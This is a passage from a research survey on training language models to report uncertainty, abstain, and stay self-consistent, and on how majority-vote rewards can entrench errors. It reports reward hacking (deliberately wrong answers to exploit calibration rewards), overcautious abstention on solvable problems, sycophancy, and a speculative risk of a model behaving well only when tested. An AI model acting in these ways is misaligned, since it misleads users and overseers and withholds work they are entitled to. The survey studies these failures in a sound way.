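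Other probes have also had trouble with unfamiliar tasks. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had people mark the unsupported words in summaries, chat replies and restaurant descriptions written by Llama 2. Probes trained on these marks detected faulty responses better than an expert annotator. But probes did poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on, and those trained on errors the researchers had planted did poorly on errors the model had made.

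### Learning to abstain from disagreement

A probe gives its result to whoever runs the model. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to alert the user when its answers are unstable. They took 2,000 training questions from each of four factual datasets and sampled ten answers to each question. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers was above a threshold, they trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer." Otherwise they trained it to repeat its usual answer, whether or not that answer was right.

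To judge the result, they measured the distance from a perfect model. If *r* is the share of questions a model gets right and *w* the share it gets wrong, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{w^2 + (1-r)^2}{2}}$$

A perfect model scores 0 and a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right scores 0.40, while one that always abstains scores 0.71. The table compares the original model with two trained versions. One learned to abstain on questions it had answered wrongly, and the other on questions with high semantic entropy.

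| Test | Original model | Trained on its wrong answers | Trained on semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers, familiar datasets | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.364 |
| One-sentence answers, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, familiar datasets | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.473 |

Training on semantic entropy gave the best result in every comparison, but it improved on the original model by only 4% to 10%. Tjandra and colleagues also report a reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates". That figure is how much lower the distance score was than with a rival method, which treated every new wording as a new answer and left the model worse than before training.

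The method depended on grouping answers accurately by meaning. The results in the table come from using a 70-billion-parameter model for the grouping. When a small entailment model did it instead, training made the one-sentence answers slightly worse than the original model's.

Tjandra and colleagues present the method as needing no known answers. This is true of its training examples, but the researchers needed the right answers to choose the entropy threshold, because they picked the one that worked best on a further 500 questions per dataset.

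### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

"I don't know" is all or nothing, whereas a stated confidence lets users decide how much risk to accept. To train a model to state its confidence, researchers need a reward that is highest when the figure is honest. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, has this property. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is −(*c* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

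$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the stated confidence, and the term before it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.24. Stating 0.95 gives a penalty of almost zero when the answer is right but about 0.90 when it is wrong, which averages 0.54.

The squaring is essential because, if the penalty were just the gap between *c* and *y*, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.4 and only 0.40 for stating 0. A model would then do best to state zero confidence in any answer that was more likely wrong than right.

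Weather forecasters scored with the Brier score can't change the weather, but a language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. A model that correctly reports a 40% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average, whereas one that gives an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by adding one point for a right answer. A model that correctly reports its chance *p* of being right then scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*<sup>2</sup>, on average. At a 40% chance it scores 0.16, compared with 0 for the absurd answer, and it scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

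In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that the combined reward becomes unsafe if the Brier penalty counts for more than the point for a right answer. With a double penalty, the honest model in the example would earn 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 and would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. They report that models trained with unsafe rewards exploit them on some questions in practical datasets.

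### Training models to state their confidence

In 2024, Xu and colleagues introduced SaySelf, which trains a model in two stages. According to Tan, Lin and colleagues, the model first learns from examples in which the stated confidence reflects how often it answered correctly, and then from a reward based on the Brier score. Damani and colleagues warn that this reward measures only calibration, so a model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

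Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the combined reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state how confident it was.

On new questions of the same kind, the RLCR model was almost as accurate as a version rewarded only for right answers (62.1% versus 63.0%). To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was right. The average gap, or calibration error, was 0.03 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the other version.

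Asking the ordinary version to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement, although the analysis also helped. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) similarly recommends letting a model do enough computation before trusting its stated confidence.

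Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models to abstain instead, which the next part covers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same combined reward by a different route. They first told Qwen3-4B in each prompt how confident it had to be before answering, and penalised errors more when this threshold was high. The model largely ignored the threshold. They then had it state its confidence, and averaged the reward it would have earned at every possible threshold. If all thresholds are equally likely, this average equals the reward used in RLCR.

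Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. Its stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a version rewarded only for right answers. It was also slightly more accurate (39.5% compared with 36.1%).

### Rewarding abstention

In TruthRL, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer when *p* is above 50%. The training method draws several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It therefore reinforces abstaining only when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

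Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on one set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read. On new questions from that set, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They then repeated the experiment without documents and tested the model on four sets, three of them unfamiliar. Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

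They also tested the models on school arithmetic, which the training had not covered. Llama trained with TruthRL got 84.6% of the problems right and abstained on 2.7%. Another version had learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had got wrong in all 256 samples. It abstained on 91.3% of the arithmetic problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them. This version had apparently learned to abstain on unfamiliar-looking questions, whether or not it could answer them.

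Rewards can cause the same excessive caution. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate score for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0.4 points, standard reinforcement learning made a small Qwen3 model abstain on every training problem. A model that almost always abstains rarely produces right answers for the training to reinforce, so it cannot easily recover.

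On this scale, TruthRL in effect gives 0.5 for abstaining, yet its models did not collapse. They could already answer between 31% and 49% of questions like those in the training set, which may have prevented collapse by providing enough right answers to reinforce.

Arora and colleagues changed what the training maximises. If *S* is the probability of a right answer, *E* the probability of a wrong one and *a* the value given to abstaining, their method maximises

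$$(1-a)\ln S + a\ln(1-E)$$

The logarithm falls steeply as *S* approaches zero, so each right answer receives more weight as right answers become rarer. The small model now got 21% of the training problems right and abstained on 58%. A single model could also learn several levels of caution, with instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". Wu and colleagues had tried to achieve something close to this with numerical thresholds, using the same training problems, but failed.

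On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the share that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the model had solved at most about 21% of the problems before, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave under the cautious instruction were right.

### Known answers or the model's own agreement

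With semantic entropy probes and the training method of Tjandra and colleagues, a model or a classifier attached to it learns to predict whether the model's answers agree with each other. RLCR, TruthRL and the methods of Wu and Arora instead train the model to predict whether an answer is right, so someone has to supply the right answers.

The difference is greatest for stable errors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong birthday in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is zero, so Tjandra and colleagues' method would train the model to keep giving that date. Training on correctness would penalise the date every time. SaySelf's examples also treat the error properly, by giving the date low confidence however often the model repeats it.

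A model trained on known answers still has to recognise stable errors on questions it has never seen, and some evidence suggests that this is possible. In the comparison of stable and varying errors described earlier, classifiers trained on right and wrong answers detected stable errors far better than semantic entropy did. In the September 2026 comparison of signals, stated confidence also beat agreement, though nobody outside the companies that made those models knows exactly how they were trained.

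Training on agreement doesn't need an answer key, so it can use any question that has a single answer, including questions nobody has answered, and mistakes in a key cannot affect it. Kossen and colleagues suggest that their entropy probes performed better on unfamiliar questions because agreement is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. A classifier trained on correctness may learn which subjects in the training set the model is good at, which may not help with other questions.

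The choice therefore depends on the available data. A company with a million unanswered customer questions could train a model on agreement among its answers and expect to catch many confabulations. The company would still need some verified answers to find out how many stable errors it had missed.

### How well the training carries over

The table shows calibration error before and after training with the combined Brier reward, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of the measure, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the others.

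| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Questions with paragraphs | Same kind | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Questions with paragraphs | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
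| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics | SimpleQA, obscure facts | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Calibration error fell by 74% to 94% on familiar questions and by 44% to 48% on unfamiliar ones. The training carried over, but stated confidence was still off by 21 to 46 percentage points.

The trained models also got better at stating lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, which AUROC measures. A model could lower its calibration error without this improvement by stating less confidence in everything. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68 after training with paragraphs and from 0.53 to 0.60 after training on mathematics. In Wu and colleagues' test on obscure facts, it rose from 0.56 to 0.70.

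Wu and colleagues describe their model's calibration on the obscure facts as on a par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its calibration error of 0.46 was close to Gemini's 0.45 but well above Grok's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10. The small model answered only about 6% of these questions correctly, so it needed to be much less confident than on the mathematics it was trained on. It had learned something general about uncertainty but still overestimated how much it knew about this subject.

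The results for abstention were similar. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other subjects. Its F1 score was 0.68 with a cautious instruction, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained with the share of its abstentions that were justified. However, a model can score well on F1 by abstaining indiscriminately. If half of the questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained on every question would score 0.67.

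Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a more general reason for caution in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was not discussing confidence training, which seems to have generalized better in these experiments. But those experiments used models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and mostly questions with short, checkable answers, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would also admit doubt in the middle of a long report or a programming task.

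### What a report cannot replace

Resampling shows what a model does when asked again, whereas its stated confidence is only a prediction about an answer. A birthday given with 30% confidence is a reason to be careful, but when a model gives conflicting dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai's birthday, at least one must be wrong, whatever confidence it states.

Resampling can also show that a model's confidence is inconsistent. Damani and colleagues drew several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. With RLCR, the total stayed close to 100% on familiar questions but was often higher on unfamiliar ones. A model that gave three different birthdays for the same person, each with 60% confidence, would have a total of 180%, but someone who saw only one of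 those answers couldn't detect the problem.

Sampling several answers helps correct errors as well as detect them. Damani and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by the model's stated confidence in it and chose the answer with the highest total weight. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, so confidence and resampling work better together than either does alone.

Later training can also make a report less reliable. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability towards whatever earns slightly more reward, until the model is nearly certain of it. They further trained Qwen3-4B, which had already had such training, on examples that included correct solutions it had written itself. Its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The tests covered the same seven tasks as the training, so they do not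 show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

A report of how unstable an answer is can be especially useful for deciding when more samples are worth the extra computing. If a model draws ten more samples only for the 30% of questions where it reports low confidence, it generates an average of four answers per question, instead of the 11 it would generate by resampling every question. Xie and colleagues did something similar with documents. Their program asked the model whether its answer was correct, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and retrieved a document only when confidence was low. On trivia questions, it achieved 95% of the possible improvement in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals.

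In that system, the program decides when to look something up. Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023) leaves more of the decision to the model, which writes special markers to request a search. Xie and colleagues warn that decisions a model writes out this way can be unreliable after reinforcement learning. Training for self-correction, such as SCoRe, teaches a model to improve its answer on a second attempt, but the training procedure always prompts that attempt. None of the methods for training confidence or abstention described here teaches a model to open a fresh context and sample its own answer again.

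Arora and colleagues' models came closer to checking themselves. One identified a discrepancy while working on a problem, wrote that it might have made a mistake, and abstained, like a dreamer who sees a sign change and correctly concludes that they are dreaming. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration and do not report how often this happened.

They also trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which uncovering a square either gives information about nearby mines or ends the game. Rewarding the model for stopping safely raised the share of puzzles it solved from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced the share it lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. The model learned to judge when uncovering another square was worth the risk, without anyone labelling when it should stop. These experiments did not test whether similar training would teach a model when to resample a factual answer.

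## What happens when agreement itself is rewarded

A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person can learn to report the disagreement by abstaining or stating low confidence. It can also learn to give the same birthday every time, which helps if the date is right but otherwise makes the model consistently repeat a made-up date.

Developers can reward agreement by sampling several answers to one question and giving points to those that match the majority. They can also ask related questions and penalise answers that conflict.

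### The case for training on consistency

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures become visible only when someone compares a model's answers. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. An answer that fits the user's opinion may look reasonable until the model gives the opposite answer to someone with the opposite opinion. The paper also mentions models that learn a fact without learning what follows from it, and models that are confidently wrong. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise contradictions between answers.

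They propose a function *φ* that scores a set of questions *x* and answers *y* together. It can be 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they conflict. One version of the training maximises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* is its ordinary score against known answers or rewards, and *λ* sets how much consistency counts. 𝔼 means an average over sampled answers.

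*L* matters because a model can be perfectly consistent and useless. Suppose *L* is the share of birthdays a model gets right. One model gets 80% right and contradicts itself on 20% of pairs of questions, so it scores 0.80 − 0.20*λ*. Another answers "3 July" for everybody. It is right about 0.3% of the time and never contradicts itself, so it scores 0.003. The second model wins on consistency alone, but with *L* included it wins only if *λ* is above about 4.

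Pres and colleagues warn that a model could also avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious. They advise combining the consistency reward with ordinary rewards for helpful, specific answers, or adding it later while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

One objection is that somebody still has to specify which answers should agree. They reply that judging whether two answers conflict is easier than producing a consistent answer, so existing models can make many of these judgments. That is plausible for birthdays, although the BSkyB example showed that a program can mistake two correct dates for a conflict. They accept that consistency could make a model rigid where context should matter, and leave open how serious this problem would be.

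A more speculative worry is that strong pressure to behave consistently could give a model a stable picture of itself. It might then recognise when people are testing it and behave well only during tests. Pres and colleagues answer that a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee, but they still want tests for deception.

### Gains without an answer key

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, rewarded biographies whose details stayed the same across samples:

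1. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people.
2. GPT-3.5 turned each claim in the biographies into a question.
3. Llama-1-7B answered each question 20 times. The share of answers in the largest group became the claim's score.
4. For each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher average score counted as better.
5. The researchers trained the model to favour the better biographies, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

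The researchers used an automatic fact-checker to test the resulting model on biographies of 59 other people. The table shows the averages for Llama-2-7B. For the last row, they scored the training biographies against Wikipedia instead of by resampling.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sampled biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
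| Preferring claims that resampling supports | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| Preferring claims that Wikipedia supports | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |

Resampling removed 60% of the errors and only 7% of the correct facts. On medical questions, it raised the share of correct facts from 63.5% to 70.4% for Llama-2, but only from 63.0% to 64.2% for Llama-1.

The scores came from a fixed model, so the model in training could not raise them by repeating itself more, but it could raise them by leaving out details on which the samples disagreed. An error that the fixed model repeated in every sample would still score 100%. A claim that contradicted all the samples could too, because the score ignores whether the claim matches the largest group of answers. For example, if a biography gave Lyon as a birthplace and all 20 sampled answers were Paris, the claim would score 100%.

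*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded agreement directly. The model answered each question 64 times, and the most common answer served as the label. An answer earned 1 point for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Training used the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
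|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 | 26.9 → 46.7 |
| AMC, easier competition mathematics | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 57.8 → 69.1 |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, four-option science | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The method worked even when most of the labels were wrong. At the start of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training on the AIME, 37% of the labels, which were the model's most common answers, were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The most common answer made up about 17% of the samples, so most wrong answers didn't match the label and correctly received no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Wrong answers match more often when there are only four options, which may help explain the smaller gains on the science questions.

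### How a wrong majority takes over

This kind of luck ends when one wrong answer is common. Suppose a model gives one wrong date 60% of the time and the right date 40% of the time. Its semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67, and a user who asks several times will probably see both dates.

Now suppose that training rewards the majority answer among 64 samples. The wrong date has about a 93% chance of winning the first vote, and each win makes the model more likely to give that date again. Once its share of the samples reaches 70%, it wins practically every vote.

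| Share of samples with the wrong date | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten samples all give the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, rewarding agreement leaves the error in place but removes the disagreement that would have signalled it. Similarly, a dreamer who learned to keep the text on signs from changing would still be dreaming, but could no longer detect it by re-reading them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general proof that this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

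Average accuracy can rise while this happens. Suppose 1,000 questions have the same 60/40 split, and the more common answer is right on 700 of them. Before training, the model is right 54% of the time. Afterwards, it always gives the more common answer and is right 70% of the time. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged all 1,000 questions before training, but would now flag none, not even the 300 that the model always gets wrong.

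Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show why the outcome is often better than this. A model learns from a batch of many questions at once, and every question changes the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Wrong votes therefore do little damage if they push the parameters in unrelated directions. A hundred pushes of size 1 add up to 100 if they share a direction, but only to about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

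One test of this reversed some of the rewards in training based on known answers. Reversing 20% at random did not change the direction of the expected update. Reversing the same share by a single rule based on response length lowered the cosine between the new direction and the original to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the rule reversed 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

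Training on majority votes even corrected some wrong majority answers. Of 134 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had not trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer beforehand. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on known answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on majority votes.

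Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail when many questions share an error, as with popular misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. For misconceptions, this means the reward is least reliable on the questions where resampling already works worst.

### Collapse in longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and with two of the three training sets it matched a model trained on the correct answers. But longer training can end in the trivial solution that Pres and colleagues warn about.

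The third set contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, so every sample matched the majority and earned full reward. Each step used only 16 questions, compared with 256 in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, so there were fewer other questions to offset shared errors, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

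Other researchers have seen similar failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of the models tested, one specialised in mathematics, stayed stable in long training on majority votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a collapse in which the model's reasoning stayed largely intact, but it gave the same kind of wrong, self-consistent final answer. Its scores on programming and general-knowledge tests hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

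A model's answers can also lose their variety without the model collapsing. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024, its accuracy stayed high, but it ended up repeating the same answer whenever it was given the same question, for nearly every question. It did this even when it was wrong, so resampling could reveal almost none of its remaining errors.

### Consistent agreement with the user

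Consistency training can strengthen bad behavior as well as false answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, such as keeping the model's most probable answer or keeping answers that agreed across formats. To measure sycophancy, they had a user propose a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and ask whether it was right.

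| Behaviour | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training on bad advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani think the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Training for consistency would then reinforce sycophancy and reduce reward hacking.

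These results don't contradict the proposal to reduce sycophancy by training a model to give the answer it would have given without hearing the user's opinion. Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that even the answers they gave without hearing an opinion often contained the fault. The effect also depended on earlier training. Among the Llama models they compared, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

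### Whether preference training already makes samples alike

Most chatbots go through preference training, which rewards the responses that people or other models prefer. This may reduce the variety of their answers, even though it doesn't reward agreement as such. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled repeated answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All the samples fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and on 28.5% with the chat version.

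On questions where all the sampled answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is no better than guessing, while the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60.

Liu tested a Mistral model after each stage of training to find which one was responsible for the loss of variety. The share of questions with a single group was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% in a Llama model trained under a different programme that also included DPO. The loss of variety therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model.

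The size of the effect is also uncertain because it depends on how the program groups answers. For one chat model, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 40% of questions when the program compared pairs of words, and for 79% when it compared numerical representations of meaning. Liu's main figures use word pairs. Base models may phrase the same answer in more ways, in which case the gap between 1.0% and 28.5% would overstate the difference in meaning.

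Resampling can remain useful even when samples become less varied. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that some fine-tuning made samples more alike and improved detectors that compare them. This could happen if right answers lose most of the variety. Suppose right answers have an average entropy of 0.6 and wrong ones 1.0. If training lowers these to 0.1 and 0.8, the samples are more alike overall, but the errors are easier to pick out. In the 60/40 example, errors become harder to detect because the wrong answers lose their variety too.

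### Safeguards and their results

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse. Holding back 1% of the hard problems, with their correct answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Taking all the labels from the original model gave similar accuracy and kept training stable, since the model could no longer change the labels by becoming more repetitive. Training on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse over three passes through the data. The researchers could choose these problems without an answer key by picking those on which the model's samples agreed most.

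Fixed labels may make training less effective. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on the original votes gave the model much less of the improvement it would have gotten from the correct answers.

Other researchers have tried to improve the vote itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the answers with an outside tool before counting them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) introduces SCOPE, which gives confident answers more weight and holds separate votes in subgroups of the samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TTRL-Guard, which aims to stop a wrong majority from driving out the right answer.

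| Safeguard | Model and test | Ordinary majority reward | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tool | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average of three mathematics tests | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| SCOPE | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 47.1% | 52.7% |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen3-4B, average of four mathematics tests | 57.6% | 59.7% |

The gains are modest, and these scores measure only accuracy. A model could improve on all of them and still repeat each of its remaining errors in every sample. The outside tool has an advantage because it can reject an answer no matter how many samples agree on it.

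Another approach is to train the model to vary its answers when it is unsure. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* uses DPO to favour varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, so that an uncertain answer is more likely to change when someone asks again. This makes the uncertainty easier to detect but doesn't correct the answer.

Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards. A developer could likewise test resampling by measuring its AUROC on questions with known answers, before and after training. Keeping a copy of the original model would also help, because in the 60/40 example the trained model gives the wrong date every time, while the old copy would still give the right one in about four samples out of ten.
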